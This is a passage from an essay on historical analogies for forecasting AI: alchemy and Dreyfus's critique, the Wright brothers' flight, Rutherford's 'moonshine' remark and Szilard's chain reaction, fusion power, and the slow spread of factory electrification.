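Newell and Simon criticised the report vigorously. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, replied at length in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968).

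Papert first objected that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology of the field's earliest work, so AI may have seemed to stagnate after 1960 only because Dreyfus had read little later work. Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play against a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

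Papert also attacked Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep. A player has about seven legal moves at each turn, which gives 7²⁰, or about 80,000 trillion, sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need some 2,500 years. Checkers programs must therefore have succeeded for some other reason, and Dreyfus had not shown that chess was a different kind of problem.

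Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus never considered the size of computers. Even if the tasks were too hard for 1950s machines, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might be able to do them. Papert distinguished four possible barriers: things that no finite machine can do, gaps in theory, a shortage of money, and a shortage of talented people. He thought the shortages of money and people mattered most, because an intelligent system would need a lot of knowledge and would have to be large.

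Papert explained the same disappointing results differently. His explanation implied that the field needed more money and bigger computers, which would be wasted if Dreyfus was right. The later growth in computing power favours Papert. However, he was just as dismissive of people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Today's neural networks start with random connection strengths and adjust them in training, so Papert also misjudged which path would work.

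Minsky and Papert's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) made a more hopeful comparison. It listed several dozen programming concepts, such as time-sharing and garbage collection, and described programming as "a curious and intricate craft". Minsky and Papert wrote that astronomy succeeded astrology once Johannes Kepler discovered regularities in how the planets move, and that these programming principles should likewise "eventually" lead to a science. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Marvin Minsky* quotes the sentence about astronomy from their 1973 book, *Artificial Intelligence*.

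This passage could be read as an answer to Dreyfus, though it mentions neither him nor alchemy. Dreyfus had already used an analogy from astronomy to criticize their colleagues Newell and Simon, who had suggested small additions to their problem-solving program when a person's reasoning differed from the program's. He compared them to the ancient astronomers who kept adding epicycles, or extra circles, to save a mistaken theory of the planets.

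The comparison with Kepler also proves less than Minsky and Papert wanted. Astrologers wanted to foretell human affairs, and Kepler's laws didn't help them do that. The laws improved predictions of where the planets would be, which astronomers had been making since antiquity. If AI followed this example, it would produce a good science of computation but no intelligent machine. Minsky and Papert also had nothing like Kepler's laws, only a list of useful concepts that couldn't be used to predict anything.

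### Alchemists and chemists

Dreyfus was right that alchemists failed to make gold, but they improved distillation and learned to make strong acids that dissolve metals. In 1669 Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while boiling down urine in search of the philosopher's stone, the substance that was supposed to turn other metals into gold. The alchemists' goal was more reasonable than it now sounds, because many of them believed that metals were compounds of the same few ingredients, in which case changing the proportions might well turn lead into gold.

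In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier published a list of elements, by which he meant substances that nobody had managed to break down further. The list included both lead and gold. In the following decades John Dalton argued that each element has its own kind of atom and that chemical reactions only rearrange atoms. Chemists could now explain why centuries of heating and dissolving had never turned one metal into another.

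Gold-making had lost most of its respectability by the early eighteenth century, decades before Lavoisier's list of elements, so he and Dalton did not put an end to alchemy. The historians William Newman and Lawrence Principe have argued that before about 1700 people hardly distinguished alchemy from chemistry. Robert Boyle, whom textbooks often present as a founder of chemistry, spent years trying to make gold, and Isaac Newton studied alchemy for decades. On this view, chemistry grew out of alchemy instead of replacing it, and the alchemists' work helped lead to chemistry even though they failed to make gold.

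Physicists eventually changed one element into another. Ernest Rutherford reported in 1919 that he had knocked protons out of nitrogen nuclei, and in 1941 physicists at Harvard turned mercury into radioactive gold. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus 79, so making gold from lead means removing three protons, which no chemical reaction can do. Removing them costs far more than the gold is worth.

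Dreyfus knew about this and made it part of his argument. People did get gold from lead, he wrote, but only after they stopped working at the alchemists' level and reached the level of the nucleus. The comparison is therefore compatible with human-level AI being possible, but it suggests that the people who achieve it may owe little to the methods of those who first tried.

### "Machine learning has become alchemy"

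Dreyfus had complained that AI programs did not work well enough. By 2017 neural networks worked very well, and Ali Rahimi, an AI researcher at Google, used the word "alchemy" to complain that nobody knew why.

Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, won an award at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, for an older paper. In his acceptance speech, quoted in the forum post *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017), Rahimi said that people liked to call machine learning the new electricity, but he preferred another analogy: "Machine learning has become alchemy." In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht explained that they used the word for a method that produces practical results, not as an insult.

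Rahimi's comparison of AI to alchemy was a criticism, though. The news article *Google AI Expert* quotes him as adding that alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold and cure diseases with leeches. He thought AI had become too important to society to develop so carelessly.

In a report that MindBlog (2018) reproduces, François Chollet, another computer scientist at Google, gave the example of the learning rate, which determines how much a program corrects itself after each mistake. Chollet said researchers adopt favourite methods for setting it without understanding why one is better than another. As a simple remedy, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers delete the parts of a program one at a time and test whether it still works. This shows which parts matter but not why, and an alchemist could have done much the same by leaving out one ingredient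 of a recipe at a time.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite plenty of evidence that they worked, because there was no guarantee that training would reach a good solution.

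LeCun's list of inventions has a selection effect, because everything on it worked. People also tried to build perpetual-motion machines before they had a theory of energy, which later showed that such machines were impossible. The list shows that a method can succeed without a theory, but not that it usually will.

His account of neural networks is better evidence because it concerns AI itself and shows what can happen when researchers wrongly decide that an approach is a dead end. Brooks has admitted to making the same mistake about back propagation.

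*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares cryptography before the work of Shannon, and later of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy. Cryptography may be a better model for what Rahimi wanted than alchemy or astrology, because cryptographers acquired a theory and kept their old goal of secret communication.

### The first-step fallacy

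Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, returned to Dreyfus's original complaint in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The paper describes four fallacies that she thinks make people overconfident about AI. One is the belief that success at a narrow task is a step along a continuum towards general intelligence. Dreyfus had called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel. Mitchell quotes a later version of his image, in which a monkey climbs the tree instead of a man. Dreyfus credited that version to his brother Stuart.

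The other three fallacies lead people to misjudge how far a machine has come. People assume, as the founders of AI did, that what is easy for a person will be easy for a machine. They use words like "read" and "understand" for programs that do something much more limited. And they assume that intelligence does not need a body.

Mitchell's main evidence was that neural networks often failed in situations unlike those they had trained on. Many had learned shortcuts, statistical associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason. So a program could outscore people on a reading comprehension test without being able to comprehend texts in general. She left open whether larger networks and more data would solve this or whether something more fundamental was missing. But she expected AI to keep alternating between optimism and disappointment, as it had since the 1950s.

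Mitchell gave Deep Blue and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as examples of systems that had been described as steps towards general AI. Nobody built a general system out of Deep Blue's chess search, whereas OpenAI's current models are much-developed descendants of GPT-3. The fallacy she described is a good reason to doubt that a success is a first step, but it doesn't help identify the successes that are. Breadth might have been a clue, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while GPT-3 could attempt many tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also leave less room for shortcuts than the tests Mitchell discussed.

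### What a wrong path does to a forecast

Alchemy is useless for predicting a date for AI, because the alchemists' work did not determine when gold could be made. Making gold required nuclear physics, and another thousand years of alchemy would not have brought it any closer. Zosimos of Panopolis, one of the earliest alchemists whose writings survive, lived around the year 300, about 1,640 years before physicists made gold from mercury. Counting the same interval from the Dartmouth meeting gives a date around the year 3600, which is not a serious forecast.

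An interval taken from genetics can only suggest how long a field takes *if it succeeds*. The comparison with alchemy is useful because it shows that a forecaster must also estimate how likely it is that present methods can reach the goal at all.

Suppose a forecaster concludes from the history of genetics that, if present methods can produce human-level AI, there is a 60% chance they will do so by 2057. She thinks there is a 70% chance that they can. If they can't, she gives researchers a 10% chance of finding another method and succeeding with it by then. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. Allowing for the possibility that present methods can't work lowers her forecast by 15 percentage points without changing her view of how long successful research takes.

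The history of alchemy can't show whether 70% is the right figure, because Dreyfus chose alchemy for its failure, just as McCarthy chose a science that had succeeded. Estimating how often fields take a wrong path would require a large sample of fields, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and neither man tried to collect one.

Critics can also support the claim by predicting what present methods will fail to do. Such a prediction is useful to forecasters if people can test it, which they can't if the critic keeps moving the limit. Dreyfus made a testable prediction when he wrote that the limit of what digital computers could achieve was probably near. Papert noted that after losing to Greenblatt's program, Dreyfus could defend this prediction only by calling a limit "near" even if it lay beyond what most people can do, or by admitting that his kind of evidence was unreliable.

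Time spent on a wrong approach also affects when a timeline should start. AI researchers largely replaced hand-written rules with trained networks but kept the name of their field. If the rules were a dead end, much of the time since 1956 went into work that today's systems do not depend on, so the field's age is weak evidence of how long the present approach needs.

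## Powered flight and atomic energy

The comparison with alchemy suggests that a field may be on a path that never reaches its goal. People who think human-level AI could come soon prefer two stories that suggest a goal may be close even when the best experts call it remote. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in September 1933, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Both stories are largely true, but retellings often omit details that change what a forecaster can learn from them.

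### Wright's fifty years

The only evidence for Wright's forecast is his own account, given seven years later. Great Aviation Quotes traces it to a speech of 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris. He confessed that in 1901 he had told Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years", and said the shock of being so wrong had kept him from predicting anything since. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* words the quotation slightly differently but also gives the figure as 50 years.

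*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives Wright's prediction as a thousand years rather than fifty. The fifty-year figure is better supported, since Wright said it in public, and it was also a much more reasonable guess.

*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a forum essay that checks several of these stories, suggests that Wright may have made the remark up, misremembered it, or said it in a moment of frustration. Frustration seems the most likely explanation. In May 1900 he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". In the summer of 1901 the brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They were working hard again a few months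 later, which suggests that he did not seriously expect to wait until 1951.

### What the brothers worked out

The Wrights began studying flight in 1896, the year the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal died in a crash. Lilienthal had steered by swinging his body. The Wrights thought control was the main unsolved problem. They solved it by twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other and the machine rolled. The side with more lift also had more drag, which swung the nose the wrong way, and in 1902 they countered this with a movable rudder.

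The Wrights also found out why their gliders lifted so little. Engineers calculated lift in pounds as k × S × V² × C, where S is the wing area in square feet, V is the speed in miles per hour, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The accepted value of k, which dated from the eighteenth century, was 0.005. The Wrights worked out from their own flights that it was closer to 0.0033. For 500 square feet of wing at 30 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, the old constant gives 1,125 pounds of lift and the new one about 740. Their 1903 machine weighed roughly 750 pounds with its pilot, so a designer using the old constant could have calculated more than enough lift for a machine that would not get off the ground.

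To measure C, the Wrights built a small wind tunnel in late 1901 and tested up to 200 miniature wings. Nobody had a usable theory of propellers, so they treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral and designed it from the same measurements. It turned about three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust, so an engine of only 12 horsepower was enough.

By the end of 1902 the Wright brothers had a glider they could steer and measurements they could trust. They still needed an engine and propellers, but they knew how to approach both problems. If Wilbur had revised his fifty-year forecast that winter, he would surely have made it much shorter. But almost nobody else had seen the measurements that would have justified the change.

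### Langley and the *New York Times*

The public could see the attempts of Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had $50,000 from the War Department and an engine over four times as powerful as the Wrights'. He launched his piloted aircraft by catapult over the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. According to Now I Know's *A Million Years, Give or Take*, it crashed straight into the water both times, leaving the pilot unhurt.

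Two days after the first crash, the *New York Times* published an editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". Its author supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. By the same reasoning, mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build a machine that could fly. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), published by EAA, an association of amateur aircraft builders, takes its title from the difference between those 69 days and the editorial's lower estimate of one million years.

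This was a forecast by historical analogy, and it has the same fault as I. J. Good's later argument from evolution, because nothing in the evolution of birds determines how fast engineers work. The author was making fun of Langley, so it is a little unfair to hold the newspaper to its exact timescale. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that the *Times* "confidently asserted" a million years, but the editorial says only "it might be assumed".

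On 10 December, after the second crash, the *Times* hoped that Langley would not put "his substantial greatness as a scientist in further peril" by continuing (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky*, 2011). This was sound advice for Langley. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* acknowledges that his machine would not fly until Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, and barely flew even then. The mistake was to treat the failure of the most prominent project as evidence about all the others.

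The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more careful denial. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as thinking it demonstrated that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. This claim covered only existing means and long distances, so a 59-second flight did not refute it. But Newcomb also thought the demonstration was about as complete as one could be, and in 1911 the magazine quoted it in a report of a flight from St. Louis to New York.

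### Why outsiders could not see it

The Wrights did not want to be seen and allowed only a few people to visit their camps between 1901 and 1903, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird*. Lienhard, an engineer who writes on the history of invention, leafed through an aeronautical journal from January 1903 and found that others in the field were in a great hurry, while the Wrights worked out of their sight.

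The Wright brothers stayed out of sight after they succeeded. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* describes how, by October 1905, they had a machine that could bank, circle and stay up for half an hour. They then stopped flying until 1908, partly because they feared spies. According to a chronology by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *Scientific American* did not declare until May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt" of their claims. An attentive reader of that magazine could therefore still have been unsure whether anyone had flown more than four years after the first powered flight.

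Outsiders did have some evidence that flight was possible, though. Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides, and in 1896 one of Langley's unpiloted models had flown over half a mile under its own power. Someone who followed the subject in 1903 could not have predicted the year, but had good reason to doubt that flight was impossible.

### Moonshine

Rutherford's remark is much better documented than Wright's. He made it on 11 September 1933 at the British Association's meeting in Leicester, and Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces two reports from the same week. *The Times* of 12 September reported that he called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power "was talking moonshine". *Nature* of 16 September has "the merest moonshine". A cable in Evening Star's *Marsh of Science*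 (1933), from New Zealand, also contains the word "moonshine". *The Times* reported his speech indirectly, so present-tense versions in quotation marks are reconstructions, but he clearly said something very close to them.

He was talking about an experiment by his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who had fired protons at lithium. When a proton hits a lithium nucleus, the two form two helium nuclei and release about 17 million electron volts, a unit used for the energy of single particles. A proton in the early experiments might carry 250,000 electron volts, so a hit released nearly seventy times the proton's energy. But only about one proton in a billion hit a nucleus, so the experiment used about 15 million times as much energy as it released.

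Rutherford was right about this, and no power station has ever run on protons fired at lithium. His mistake, like that of the *Times* editorial on Langley, was to judge the known method correctly and then speak as if no other were possible. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, ranks him foremost among the pioneers of nuclear physics, so he can't be excused as ignorant of the field. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, thinks Rutherford suspected that neutrons might work and played down the prospect to postpone a terrible weapon. If so, the remark is little evidence of how well experts forecast, but it is a reason to be wary of what they say in public.

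### A day for the idea, twelve years for the bomb

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was staying at a hotel in Russell Square in London. According to *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on the risks of AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Szilard read the report in *The Times* at breakfast, went for a walk and thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons.

A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If a neutron splits a nucleus and the pieces include more neutrons, those can split more nuclei without anyone supplying more energy. Physicists describe such a reaction by k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting that cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and a single splitting leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) splittings in total, counting the first. That is 2 for a k of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. At 1 the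 reaction sustains itself, and above 1 it grows. With a k of 2, splitting a kilogram of uranium takes about eighty doublings.

Russell writes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to "essentially solved" in under 24 hours. This is too strong, because Szilard did not know of any element that could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea in 1934 and searched for such an element for years without success. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found signs of uranium splitting only in December 1938, and they were not trying to build a reactor. Szilard showed in March 1939 that the splitting releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. The idea came about a day after Rutherford's speech, the element five years after it, the reactor nine years after and the bomb nearly twelve.

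The philosopher Toby Ord, who told the story in his book *The Precipice*, notes that people dispute exactly when Szilard had his idea and how much of the puzzle he had solved. He also notes that Rutherford's pessimism annoyed Szilard and set him looking for a way around it. *Failures in technology forecasting?* argues that this makes Rutherford's error less surprising. One reader objected that it makes matters worse, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his own dismissal would prompt the discovery. The reader has a point about unpredictability, but if the speech prompted the idea, the one-day gap between them doesn't show how soon breakthroughs usually follow denials.

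In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility", and less than four years later he was running one. According to Ord, when asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi's forecast may have been a good one, though it is supposed to be another mistake, because an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. To find out, we would need to know how often the other events to which he gave 10% happened, and nobody has collected those forecasts. Rabi's reply is the more useful part of the story, because it separates how likely something is from whether to prepare for it.

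Fermi could track progress toward a reactor by measuring k, the neutron multiplication factor, which must reach 1 for a chain reaction to sustain itself. His first test pile in 1941 gave a k of about 0.87, and measurements the next summer showed that a big enough pile would exceed 1. Someone looking for useful energy would have found almost none at either date. When a technology has a threshold like this, people who measure the right quantity can see steady progress that others miss because they are looking for useful output.

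The timing also depended on secrecy and money. The American government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb, and *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, a forum essay, supposes that without it the bomb would have come several years later. McCarthy is credited with saying that AI needed several great discoveries as well as a fraction of a Manhattan Project. Comparable progress in AI would be harder to hide for three years, because AI companies compete for customers and release many of their models, which outsiders then test.

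### What AI writers take from the two cases

Russell had used the story five years before his book, in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). Brooks had suggested that human-level AI was centuries away, and Russell replied that sometimes only hours separate an expert's denial from the decisive idea. He added that this proved nothing about AI ending the world, and that he needed only a convincing argument for a non-negligible possibility.

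The book's moral is that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", particularly when our future is at stake, though on the same page Russell calls success in AI "quite unlikely" within the next few years. He is arguing against the claim that human-level AI will never come or is too far off to matter. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* argues against the same claim without using Rutherford. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, Russell writes there, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long the work would take. This seems a better argument than the one from Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, since it holds even if the predicted date is right.

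Yudkowsky draws further lessons from the two cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues that people who say "fifty years" often mean only that they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. The timing depends on the people who know most, but everyone else judges by what they know themselves. Researchers also judge a problem by how hard it would be with their present tools. Rutherford's generation had to split atoms by laborious bombardment, but the people who succeeded in releasing atomic energy did not.

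The argument about feelings explains both stories well, but it applies equally to people who expect success soon. In 1957 Simon felt that he had the elements of a theory, and his feeling that he *did* see how to proceed was no better guide. Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He writes that people were also saying "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years off, and that anyone who concludes that timelines are predictable has learned the wrong lesson. He thinks the best forecasters may have said, both decades ahead and the day before, that success could come tomorrow or take decades.

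More recent writers use the cases similarly. UnHerd's *AI's 1930s moment* (2025) considers what an educated person should have believed in the early 1930s, when Rutherford dismissed atomic power but the chemist Frederick Soddy had been predicting it since 1909. It compares them to today's neural network pioneers, among whom Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of human extinction while LeCun calls the idea ridiculous. The essay argues that a layperson who cannot judge between such experts should be uncertain and therefore rather afraid. This is reasonable, but Soddy made his case 36 years before the bomb, so a reader who agreed with him in 1909 would have been right about the physics without knowing when the bomb would arrive.

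The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that Szilard helped to warn the American president about atomic weapons in 1939 but could not have told him that the first would be ready for testing in six years. The book therefore gives no date for dangerous AI.

In 2026, two people who had told these stories were still not predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February podcast, reports Russell as saying that human-level AI is several major breakthroughs away and that scaling has only hidden the limits of present methods. Ord told Wiblin, in an interview recorded in July, that it could easily be more than a decade off. Neither contradicts himself, because Szilard's walk shows that one missing breakthrough need not take long but doesn't show how long several will take.

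### Surprise at short range

After a conference panel had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panelists for a prediction that could be checked sooner. He wanted the *least* impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that a robot would not put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was confident that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were scoring 50 to 60% at the time.

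Within months a paper reported 70%. Programs passed 80% in 2019, apparently just after the two years were up, so the expert was probably right, but only narrowly. The panel's silence suggests that they had not based "very far off" on any detailed picture of what would happen next. It does not show that they were wrong about the long run, because someone can have good grounds for a long-run forecast without being able to say what won't happen in the next two years.

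Forecasters with good records get surprised too. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, superforecasters, who do consistently well in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. As with Fermi's ten percent, one case isn't enough to tell whether the forecasters were badly calibrated or unlucky.

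Some late surprise is unavoidable even with perfect forecasts. If success is equally likely in every year, the expected wait is as long the day before success as it was at the start, which would also explain why McCarthy's range never changed. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared such a wait to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. If Wright's fifty years meant a 2% chance each year, the chance of success within two years was 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Wright would therefore have been surprised whether his forecast was foolish or sensible.

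### Another century, and a goal still ahead

The development of powered flight looks sudden only if it is counted from 1901. In 1799, 104 years before the Wrights flew, the English baronet George Cayley engraved a silver disc with the basic layout of an aeroplane: fixed wings for lift, a separate means of propulsion, and a tail for steering. The interval from Mendel to the genetic code was similar, at 101 years. People can therefore use the history of flight to argue either that hard problems take a century or that they are solved very quickly. An interval as long as the one from Cayley to the Wrights, counted from the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, would end in 2060. One as long as the Wrights' own seven years, from 1896 to 1903, would have ended in 1963.

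Physicists also expected fusion power to arrive soon, and they are still waiting for it. Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The United States exploded a fusion device in 1952, which showed that the energy was there. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control its release within two decades. He had a good precedent, since the first fission power station had started up nine years after the first fission bomb.

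In January 1958 British researchers announced that their machine ZETA had probably achieved fusion. Cockcroft, whose proton experiments Rutherford had been discussing in 1933, told reporters that he was 90% certain. The neutrons they had taken as evidence of fusion turned out to have another source, and the British withdrew the claim within months. The episode illustrates expert overoptimism about as well as Fermi's ten percent estimate illustrates excessive pessimism, but people rarely cite it for that purpose.

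In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion experiment than its lasers had put into the fuel, 3.15 megajoules against 2.05, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. By late 2026, 74 years after the first fusion bomb, no fusion plant was selling electricity. Part of the reason is money. American planners had warned in 1976 that a demonstration plant would never be built on the smallest budget they considered. Still, convincing proof that fusion was possible clearly did not mean that fusion power was imminent.

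| Forecast | Made in | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright: powered flight | 1901 | 50 years | 2 years |
| *New York Times*: a flying machine that works | 1903 | 1 to 10 million years | 69 days |
| Bhabha: fusion as a source of energy | 1955 | 20 years | over 71 years so far |
| Simon: a computer as world chess champion | 1957 | 10 years | 40 years |

These four examples are as hand-picked as anyone else's, so the even split between early and late isn't meaningful. But they show how easily a writer could fill such a table with either kind of error.

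### Stories that people retell

*Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that Russell, Ord and Yudkowsky all draw on the same few cases, and suggests that they may have got them from one another. It also argues that, even if every detail were right, such cases would be almost no evidence of whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. Suppose that experts have called a thousand technologies remote and were right about 99% of them. That leaves ten failures, more than enough for a writer who needs four. The writer would also find four if the experts were right only 1% of the time.

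The stories can also lead people to confuse two probabilities. People who tell them start with a breakthrough and look back for someone who denied it, whereas a forecaster starts with a denial and wants to know what comes next. Suppose experts call 200 goals remote and another 20 near, and 10 goals in each group are reached within a decade. Half of the breakthroughs were then ones that experts had called remote, even though a goal they called remote had a 5% chance of being reached within the decade, against 50% for one they called near.

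The numbers are invented, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Nobody can work it out from the Wright and Rutherford examples, because people don't retell the cases where someone called something remote and was right, such as the engineers who told Cayley's contemporaries that they would not live to fly.

How much the two cases should change someone's view therefore depends on their starting estimate. Someone who gave human-level AI no chance of arriving within ten years because a leading expert could not see how to build it should abandon that reasoning, since it failed with Rutherford. But Szilard's walk is no reason for someone who already put the chance at one in five to raise it to one in two.

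## Electricity and the slow spread of inventions

People compare AI with genetics, alchemy, flight and atomic energy to argue about how long a discovery will take. To argue about AI's effect on the economy, they usually compare it with electricity. This comparison is about diffusion, the spread of a finished invention through firms and households, which begins only once the invention is on sale.

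Electricity was slow both to become a product and to raise productivity. In 1831 Michael Faraday showed that moving a magnet through a coil of wire produces a current, but Thomas Edison didn't begin selling electric power until 1882, 51 years later. American factories then took about forty more years to get large productivity gains from it. Writers on AI who say that electricity took forty years mean this second interval. It began when electric power was already on sale, so it can't be used to predict when anyone will invent human-level AI.

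### Why factories waited

The economic historian Paul David wrote about the slow spread of electricity to explain a puzzle of his own time. Computers, lasers and new materials were arriving quickly, but measured productivity was hardly growing. David (1990) pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that an observer in 1900 could have been just as puzzled about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

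Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, give the horsepower of American factories every few years. Dividing their figures produces these percentages:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Share of motor horsepower running on purchased electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

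Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, uses a slightly larger total and gets 78% for 1929. He also explains why a motor was of limited use in a factory built for steam. There, one engine turned steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

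Manufacturers at first replaced only the steam engine and left the shafts and belts in place. In the 1890s some began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The last step was to give every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. They could also put up lighter buildings, because the roof no longer had to carry the shafts.

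Cheaper power was a minor benefit. Fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product, so a factory that halved its energy bill cut that cost by at most 1.5%. Rearranging the work brought much larger gains. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so their results were probably better than average. But engineers evidently knew the source of the gains some twenty years before most factories achieved them.

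David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mainly to the old plants, which still worked and were not worth replacing. Electricity also stayed expensive until 1914–17, when large regional power companies began to cut their rates. By 1919 factories were buying more of the power for their motors than they generated themselves, as the last column of the table shows. Investment conditions were good in the 1920s, and firms built new single-storey plants around unit drive.

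Productivity then rose very quickly. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and 72% in the next ten.

Electric motors' share of factory power rose from 5% to 55% during the period of slow growth. Anyone counting motors in 1919 would have thought the change was half complete, but many of the motors were still turning shafts, and most of the economic gain was still to come.

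### One country, one decade

The forty-year delay depended on economic conditions as well as on the technology. David and Wright argue that technology alone does not adequately explain the surge of the 1920s, because labour had also become much more expensive. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers longer. If immigration had continued, the surge might have been smaller or come later.

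Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared the use of electricity in American, British, French, German and Japanese manufacturing and found no general productivity bonus from electrification. A forecaster who treats the American 1920s as the normal result is therefore relying on an unusually good case.

David was right to expect a delay before computers raised productivity, but the history of electricity was a poor guide to how long the gains would last. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, a few years after his article, but slowed again about a decade later. The surge of the 1920s, by contrast, began a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

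### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this kind of history to AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the phrase does not mean that AI is unimportant. They use it to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They predict that AI will change the economy over decades, with the longest delays in work where mistakes are dangerous.

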